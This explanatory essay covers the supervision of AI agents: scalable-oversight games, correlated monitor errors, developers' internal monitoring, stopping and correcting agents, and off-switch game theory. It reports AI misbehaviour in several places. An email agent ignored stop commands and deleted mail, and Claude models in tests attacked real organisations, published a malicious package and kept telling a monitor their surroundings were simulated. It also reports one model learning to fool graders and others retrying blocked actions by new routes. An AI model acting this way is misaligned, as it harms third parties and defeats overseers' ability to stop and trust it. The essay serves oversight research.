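These numbers show that people could not have done the job, but not that Claude did it well. Anthropic's first search, in which AI agents looked through about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and Anthropic came across that set only while gathering material to share with METR. The larger search found all four incidents again and no others as severe. That is mildly reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually similar.

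Judging work is easier than doing it for some tasks but not for others. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, while checking them takes one multiplication. But sabotaging a program can be easier than checking it for sabotage, because a saboteur needs only one input on which the program does something harmful, while a reviewer has to rule out every such input.

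### Testing weaker supervisors on stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far a weaker supervisor can be behind. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the supervision. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

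*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They fitted lines to the results and used the lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

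| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out through discussion which player is secretly killing them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
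| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but its 51.7% is close to no supervision, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate is meant to help because a judge who could not find the flaw in a persuasive argument may recognise it when an equally able opponent points it out. In this version, two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could not see the source text. The trend is more encouraging, because more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters did not become better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which interacting with a stronger model made judges more accurate.

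Debate depends on the debaters really opposing each other. Two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility Engels and colleagues left out of their experiment. This is a problem of integrity that a more competent judge would not necessarily solve.

The results on code are more encouraging than the 10% figure, which comes from extending the fitted lines. In the actual matches, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, meaning that the program passed its ordinary tests but failed on the chosen input. Once a model had made a working backdoor, its general ability made no difference to whether the Guard noticed. However, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that many of these backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and that real attacks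 can be spread over several files.

All of these were games in which researchers had told a model to misbehave, and the models used are now well behind the best. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current systems would perform. The finding that extra ability helps the supervisor in some tasks and the supervised system in others is more likely to last, because it follows from what each task demands. Whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one depends on the kind of work, so developers have to test each kind separately.

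#### Supervision in steps

The argument also relies on a chain, in which each system that passes supervision becomes the supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. If there are *n* steps, and the Guard's chance of success at step *j* is *p*ⱼ, the whole chain succeeds with probability

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Using more steps makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, so each step is more likely to succeed, but it also adds more chances to fail. Suppose that skill at supervision rises point for point with general ability, and that the task gives Guards a 700-point lead over equally able Houdinis. A Houdini with a 1,000-point advantage in general ability then leads by 300, and a single step of supervision succeeds 15% of the time. With six steps of about 167 points each, the Guard leads by about 533 points at every step and succeeds 95.6% of the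 time, so the whole chain succeeds about 76% of the time. A seventh step would slightly lower the chain's chance of success.

The chain helps this much only because the task strongly favours the Guard. On tasks where a Houdini beats an equally able Guard, Engels and colleagues find that a single step works best but succeeds less than half the time.

Even a 76% success rate would not be enough if developers had to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round fails with probability *f*, and any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. At 76% per round, that chance falls to 58% after two rounds and 44% after three.

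The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a system that passes supervision is a reliable supervisor. Both assumptions are doubtful. A Guard might win because the Houdini failed to do any harm, which is no evidence that the Houdini would report honestly on its successor. If every system in the chain learned from similar data, the same blind spot could go undetected through all six steps.

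### When supervisors share errors

A second monitor can catch harmful actions that the first one misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and someone reviews any action that either one flags. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1) would get past both.

If their misses tend to coincide, the benefit is smaller. Let *p* be the miss rate of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they miss exactly the same actions. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, the correlation is

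ρ = (P(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor cuts misses by less than half, rather than by the nine-tenths expected if misses were uncorrelated. When the first monitor misses an action, the second also misses it 55% of the time. If a company's agents take ten harmful actions a day, about one goes undetected every two days, rather than one every ten days. Even a correlation of 0.11 would double the share that both monitors miss, from 1% to 2%.

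A less capable monitor can therefore be the better addition. A second monitor that misses 30% of harmful actions, but independently of the first, brings the combined miss rate down to 3%, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate but correlated one. However, independence also increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, together they flag about 2% if their false alarms are independent and about 1.5% if these also correlate at 0.5.

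There is evidence that language models do share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of similarity based on how much two models' mistakes overlap. The measure corrects for chance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The study found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

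The second finding is more worrying for AI supervision. Developers want capable monitors because capable agents make mistakes that are hard to spot, but if the trend has continued, those monitors are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. Choosing a monitor from another company may help less than expected, since the trend extends beyond copies of one model. The study does not establish how strongly two monitors' misses correlate on a particular job, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration. A company would have to measure its own figure on cases with known answers.

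Similarity also has an advantage, since a monitor closely related to the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have understood their cryptic messages better than an unrelated one. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents mainly with its most powerful models but also runs older models over the same work, which is a reasonable compromise.

### Who supervises the supervisor

If an AI agent needs a supervisor because people cannot be sure of it, an AI supervisor seems to need one for the same reason, and so does the system that supervises the supervisor. METR faced this problem when it had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of an attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's models, includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment. Claude may well find real mistakes, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that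 there are none, because the section is partly meant to assess Claude's integrity.

In practice the chain of supervisors is short, because each level has less to examine than the one below. Anthropic's scan for web addresses and similar signs passed only about 2% of the transcripts to Claude, and a person needs to read only what Claude picks out. But nobody sees what the lower levels discard, so people who supervise a monitor have to examine what it did not flag as well as what it did.

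People can end the regress by checking a sample of the monitor's judgements. A random sample would rarely include a miss, so planting harmful cases is more efficient. If a monitor catches all of 299 independent planted cases, its operator can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of similar cases. This estimate does not apply to kinds of harm that nobody planted.

This test can also fail if the monitor recognises the planted cases, because a monitor without integrity could report those and not the real ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Planted cases should therefore look like ordinary work, which is easier to arrange for a forged invoice than for an attempt to take over a data centre.

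Another way to end the regress is to put a simpler monitor at the top or bottom of the chain. A fixed rule that searches for web addresses has no goals, and anyone who can read the rule can see what it does, so its integrity is hardly in question. Its mistakes are also unlikely to resemble a language model's. But it works only for the narrow task it was written for, and it cannot distinguish a harmless visit to a website from an attack.

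Someone has to notice when even a simple monitor stops working, as Bainbridge observed of alarms. In a modern case, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. The classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, was a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

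#### Formal checks

A mathematical guarantee would be the most satisfying end to the regress, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for obtaining formal safety guarantees from several imperfect overseers, which may be people, smaller models or a mixture. Each overseer *i* gives a score *q*ᵢ to the action *a* that an agent proposes in situation *s*, and another score to a baseline action *a*₀. The method adds up the differences:

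Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The total is a penalty for moving away from the baseline. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file, the baseline is to leave it alone, and three overseers each rate the baseline 0.9 for safety. If they rate the deletion 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0, most of which comes from the third overseer. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, it also penalizes actions that the overseers rate much higher than the baseline.

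The calculation also shows why a formal method still needs independent overseers. If all three overlook the same danger and rate the deletion 0.9, the penalty is zero. Even a method proven to combine the scores correctly cannot detect a danger that none of them reflects. The guarantee is most useful when at least one overseer reliably reacts to the harm in question, which requires the same kind of testing as for any other monitor.

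With any of these methods, a person still has to decide how much testing is enough. But if someone does the testing, that person needs to trust only the quality of a few hundred test cases and some simple rules, rather than an agent's good behaviour over millions of actions.

### How developers monitor their own agents

AI developers already rely on AI monitors inside their own companies, where agents often have access to valuable code and computing power. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in its first five months. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

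That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. The absence of top-level alerts could mean that the agents did not scheme or that the monitor missed their scheming. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that people might have missed. This is good evidence that the monitor catches at least as much as busy employees do, but it has the same weakness as AISI's test of its cheating monitor, which used only cases that people had spotted.

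A monitor also has to receive work before it can judge it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes an exercise in which METR estimated how much of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents the company's monitoring could cover. For agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%. If harmful actions were spread evenly over that traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of the harmful actions in the traffic it received would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful actions. At the lower end of METR's range, OpenAI would gain more from extending its coverage than from perfecting the monitor for the traffic it already covers.

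The exercise was a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's internal systems. METR had run an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned agents that these companies use internally. Outside evaluators are another partial answer to the regress because they have less reason than the developer to accept a reassuring result, but what they can find depends on what the developer shows them.

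#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concludes that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Part of its argument is that safeguards, including automated monitoring, would stop a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe. Anthropic considers this "likely" for misalignment it knows about and for unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that is pervasive. The difference makes sense if the monitor is also a Claude model, because pervasive misalignment might affect the monitor too.

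METR published its assessment of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

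Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Because Anthropic could have blocked criticism, the criticism in the review is more credible than praise would be.

Someone can agree that the risk is low without endorsing the monitors, because Anthropic's case also relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That claim will become harder to defend as models improve, and the case will then depend more on the monitoring.

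## Stopping, disconnecting and correcting a system

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on the results. Suppose a company's AI agent is tidying a shared drive and starts deleting files that people still need. The operator can intervene in several ways, but each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

| Intervention | What the operator does | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Makes the agent wait for approval before it deletes anything | The person may approve a bad deletion |
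| Pausing | Halts the agent but keeps its place in the task | The agent will resume with the same fault |
| Shutdown | Ends the program | Half-finished work stays half-finished |
| Disconnection | Cuts the agent off from the drive or the network | Commands it has already sent may still take effect |
| Takeover | Does the rest of the work by hand | The person needs the time and skill to do it |
| Undoing | Restores the deleted files from a backup | The agent may delete them again |
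| Repair | Changes the agent so that it spares such files | The files it has already deleted stay deleted |

The operator will usually need more than one of these, and the order matters. If the operator restores the files while the agent is still running, the agent can delete them again. It is better to pause or disconnect the agent first, then restore the files, and repair the fault before letting the agent resume.

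Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which the company undid training or repaired the training process. In February, it noticed that a model in training was learning to fool its graders. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks on which it practised. Without this change, the model would probably have learned the same habit again. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and fixed these before reinstating them.

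Undoing a change depends on having kept a copy of the earlier version. Anthropic had one from three days earlier. But nobody can undo the leak of a customer list, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Handing over control

ISO/IEC define a *transfer of control* as a change of the controller that controls a system. One controller disengages by releasing a set of control points, and another engages by taking them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer itself does not steer the system. For example, a pilot who has just taken over from the autopilot has not yet turned the aircraft.

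If the autopilot disengages before the pilot takes over, nobody is controlling the aircraft. Requiring the pilot to confirm the transfer guards against this, but she can confirm that she has the controls without understanding what the aircraft is doing. ISO/IEC warn that there can be uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. A person who has to take over suddenly may also be out of practice, like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

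The *cost of control* is the resources a control uses, such as time, energy and material, plus its effects on everything outside the system. Because of these effects, a control can work perfectly and still do more damage than it prevents. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is about to do $50,000 of damage. Preventing that is worth $5,000 on average, which justifies a pause that costs $200 but not a shutdown that costs $20,000. An operator can therefore reasonably use a cheaper intervention on weaker evidence.

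Designers can make stopping a system less disruptive. ISO/IEC define an *atomic operation* as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the database agent from the first section moved each record in an atomic operation, an operator could halt it at any moment and find every record in one table or the other.

### When stopping is dangerous

An off switch is a good safeguard if "off" is a safe state. This is true of most office software but not of an aircraft in flight, where switching off the flight controls would cause a crash. To reach a safe state, someone or something has to land the aircraft first. Similarly, if a hospital switches off a system that monitors patients' vital signs, the patients still need monitoring, so switching it off is safe only if enough nurses are free to take over.

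Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine the common argument that people can always switch off a dangerous computer. The argument assumes that people can identify the danger in time and reach the components responsible, and that stopping those components will not create a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that these conditions often hold. When they do not, an organisation may still have the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but no workable way to do without it.

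People can come to depend on a harmless system as much as on a dangerous one, so this problem has little to do with the system's goals. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for the transition. They do not measure how well these remedies work, but the case for testing is strong, because a hospital that has never rehearsed a day without its patient-monitoring system does not know what harm stopping it would cause.

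### Interventions that let the system resume

An emergency stop can also fail because people are reluctant to use it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that a full stop may cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to let the process run on or find a way around stopping it.

Herrmann gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which the assistant switches back on and signals that it has done so.

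Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for temporary changes like this one and sorts them into six levels by the mental effort they take. At the lowest level, a driver pauses an automatic parking system until a group of children has passed. Higher up, users temporarily adjust a threshold or experiment to see how the system responds. At the top, they manage side effects across several systems at once, for example by delaying appliances in a smart home until the sun is back. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them on users.

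Frequent interventions suggest that the system needs repair. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change the assistant. Resuming on a timer suits only some faults. It works for the truck because the traffic that caused the problem moves on. An agent that is deleting the wrong files would continue deleting them when the timer ran out, so it should resume only after someone has found the fault.

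### The time condition

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect first:

*t*(detection) + *t*(decision) + *t*(transmission) + *t*(effect) < *t*(harm)

Suppose the agent on the shared drive deletes 20 files a second. A monitor detects the problem after 3 seconds and alerts a person, who takes 60 seconds to read the alert and decide to stop the agent. The stop command then takes 1 second to arrive, and the agent takes 2 seconds to halt. The agent deletes 1,320 files in those 66 seconds. If a program sends the stop command as soon as the monitor detects the problem, the agent halts after 6 seconds and deletes 120 files. If the agent needs a person's approval before it starts and the person refuses, it deletes no files.

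Whether losing 120 files is acceptable depends on the company. If it can tolerate losing 200, *t*(harm) is 10 seconds, so the automatic stop meets the condition and the human stop does not. If one of the first few files is irreplaceable, only approval beforehand is early enough.

Approval looks best in this example because the operator refuses the command. In the study that Anthropic commissioned, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the operator refused at the same rate, and a human stop followed each wrong approval, the average loss would be 0.864 × 1,320, or about 1,140 files. An automatic stop without approval would lose far fewer. Combining approval with an automatic stop would reduce the average loss to about 104 files.

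The company can also increase the time available. If it limits the agent to one deletion a second, the agent deletes only 66 files even if a human has to stop it. If deleted files go to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, the operator has that long to notice, and the other delays hardly matter. Stock exchanges similarly gain time when they halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

#### Measuring whether people can react

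Carmakers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to sort faults by how many drivers, or other people in traffic, could avoid the resulting harm.

| Class | Meaning | Share of people able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
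| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

A sudden increase in radio volume is clearly C0, while a complete brake failure at speed is likely to be C3. Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises to assign a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. For a fault that could kill people in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D, so the manufacturer has to do more to prevent faults that drivers are less able to control.

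A fault that 89% of drivers can handle still counts as difficult to control. To put a fault in a better class, engineers need evidence that more drivers can cope. As with planted cases for a monitor, it takes 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% can, and 29 to show with the same confidence that at least 90% can. Few manufacturers would want to test a brake failure on 299 ordinary drivers, so engineers often have to estimate the share who could cope.

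It would be useful to apply the same scale to AI agents. Anthropic's testers would fall well within C3, although rejecting a prompt is much easier than controlling a skidding car. The comparison is rough, because a driver usually knows that something is wrong, while many of the testers may not have. Still, a company that measured its own supervisors this way would find out whether it could rely on them.

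### An agent that went on deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, let the open-source agent OpenClaw go through her e-mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the exchange. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began clearing old mail in bulk.

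Yue was watching on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. It kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she killed all the processes on the machine.

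OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them. Yue's messages refer to deletion, so the agent almost certainly deleted some, but the number is less certain. One of its commands was meant to "trash" old mail, so she may have been able to recover it.

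The hold for approval failed because it existed only as a sentence in the text the model was reading, and it disappeared when that text did. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it would have enforced the hold even after that sentence was gone. The stop command also failed, apparently because the software did not recognise Yue's words as a command to stop. OpenClaw (2026) soon released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so a user who types a longer sentence may have the same problem.

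By the ISO/IEC definition, the agent was out of control from the phone, but the Mac mini was still a working control point. Yue needed one that worked from where she was. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but this didn't fix the problem, because the next compaction could remove the promise just as the earlier one had removed the instruction.

### Isolation that was missing

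In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had committed break-ins during cybersecurity tests that its staff believed were disconnected from the internet. The tests, built by a partner called Irregular, required the models to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some of the models found real organisations online and attacked them as part of the exercise.

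Anthropic counts seven such runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching any of them live would have had hours to stop it. Anthropic started looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incident dated from January and was discovered in August, more than six months later. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

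In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. In this case, shutting down the model once the package was online would have prevented the later break-in but would not have withdrawn the package.

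The models' own behavior was an unreliable safeguard. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case as closely as the others, but giving models a working way to abort a task seems an easy improvement.

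In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Both accounts seem right, because the open connection made the attacks possible and a more careful model would not have carried them out.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those of Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which examines records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's chain of thought and about half without it. Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated,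 and the monitor had accepted this.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a human decision, and it alerts a person. Outside partners must now verify the isolation before every test. They should also first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Prompts should contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims about the environment. This is a sensible change, because the instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, which would make a claim that there is no internet access false.

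### Why a system might avoid correction

Nothing suggests that OpenClaw was trying to keep Yue from stopping it. But there is an old argument that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to resist being stopped.

The argument concerns systems that plan, meaning that they choose the actions that best achieve a goal. A system usually cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so for almost any goal, a plan that keeps the system running is better than one that lets people stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument does not assume that the system fears death or has been instructed to protect itself. The same reasoning applies to correcting a system, because once engineers change its goal, it will no longer pursue the old one.

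Some critics reply that an AI system has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. This is true of systems that make no plans, or whose plans never take their off switch into account, but the argument is about systems whose plans do. A stronger objection is that the argument assumes the system treats its goal as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption.

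The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

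- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a perfect human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 4 because the human prevents the harmful cases and allows the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about what she wants, so the robot does not need a separate goal of obedience.

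#### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once, so deferring no longer has an advantage. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the break-even error rate is the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good should therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Overconfidence reduces the robot's incentive to defer, just as an incompetent supervisor does.

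Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less rational human. If β is 5, the human is wrong 45% of the time about an action worth 1 but only 12% of the time about an action worth 10. They illustrate the model's limits with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch.

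Real supervisors also make mistakes on important matters, as Anthropic's testers did. But the testers erred by approving too much, which affects the robot's incentive differently. Suppose the human never stops a good action and lets 86.4% of bad ones through. Deferring is then worth 6 − 0.864 × 4, or about 2.5, which is still more than the 2 from acting without asking. The robot therefore has a reason to keep this supervisor, provided that asking reduces the value by less than the difference of about 0.5. Its incentive to defer doesn't show that the supervision works, since she prevents very little harm.

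Making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary if the human is imperfect, because without it the robot disables the switch.

#### Other limits of the game

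*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override disadvantages a system whatever its goal, and treats the off-switch result as the strongest reply. It also stresses a limitation, acknowledged by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that the human in the game is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good and then decide, it would get the full 6, whereas deferring would give it only 6 − 10*e*. Any human error would then be a reason to bypass her.

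The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, if the robot knows that some files are duplicates but the human cannot see this, she might reasonably refuse a deletion that would benefit her. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer to her less.

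These results are about ideal decision-makers. Today's agents run on language models, which do not generally choose actions by calculating the value of their users' preferences, so the theorem does not predict what they will do. The best evidence from Anthropic's tests is mixed. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the points where auto mode would have blocked it, the model often tried a similar action by another route, but it made only fairly simple changes and did not attack auto mode itself. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these trials. The behavior looks more like persistence with a task than a plan to escape control, but in either case a person trying to stop the model would have to deal with its workarounds.

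Agents also make many decisions in a row, while the robot in the original game makes only one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and at each step the system can act or ask. The system's incentive to ask then comes from rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

Over many steps, a system can obey every stop command and still escape correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore also requires that the system not gradually erode its overseers' control and that any agents it creates accept correction too. For example, an agent deleting files from a shared drive could pass its remaining deletions to a second agent and then shut down on command. It would have obeyed the operator, but the second agent would keep deleting files.

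## How the properties of a technology limit supervision

A supervisor has to see what a system is doing, judge whether it is going wrong, send a command that takes effect, and have enough time for all of this. Supervision can fail even when a system has no tendency to resist correction, for instance because the system works too fast or too far away. Developers know most of these properties before they release a system, so they can predict which part of supervision will suffer.

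### Speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents findings on this "flash crash" from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

A fund manager used a program to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to an index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for the next three. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. Too few other traders wanted to buy, and for the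 next minute and a half the high-frequency traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest grew and prices began to recover. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to realise that trading has stopped. The safeguard could act in time because the exchange had set its trigger beforehand and nobody had to make a judgement on the day.

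The operator of the selling program, however, had about 13 minutes to stop it after it started at 2:32. In that time, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 45 a second. Speed became decisive only near the end, when the programs were reacting to one another. Before that, the harder task was to recognise that a program doing exactly what its operator wanted had become dangerous.

The pause did not stop the original program either. It kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The pause also applied only to E-Minis, while a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares.

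Speed limits supervision mainly by leaving supervisors less time to act. An automatic pause can restore some of that time if a measurable quantity shows when something is going wrong. A stock exchange can use prices to trigger a pause. An AI agent reorganising a company's files has no equivalent measure, so its designers have to rely on cruder signs, such as the number of deletions per minute.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

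Supervisors cannot see reasoning that a model keeps hidden. As an earlier section explained, an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it has to write some of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, expresses this limit as a number.

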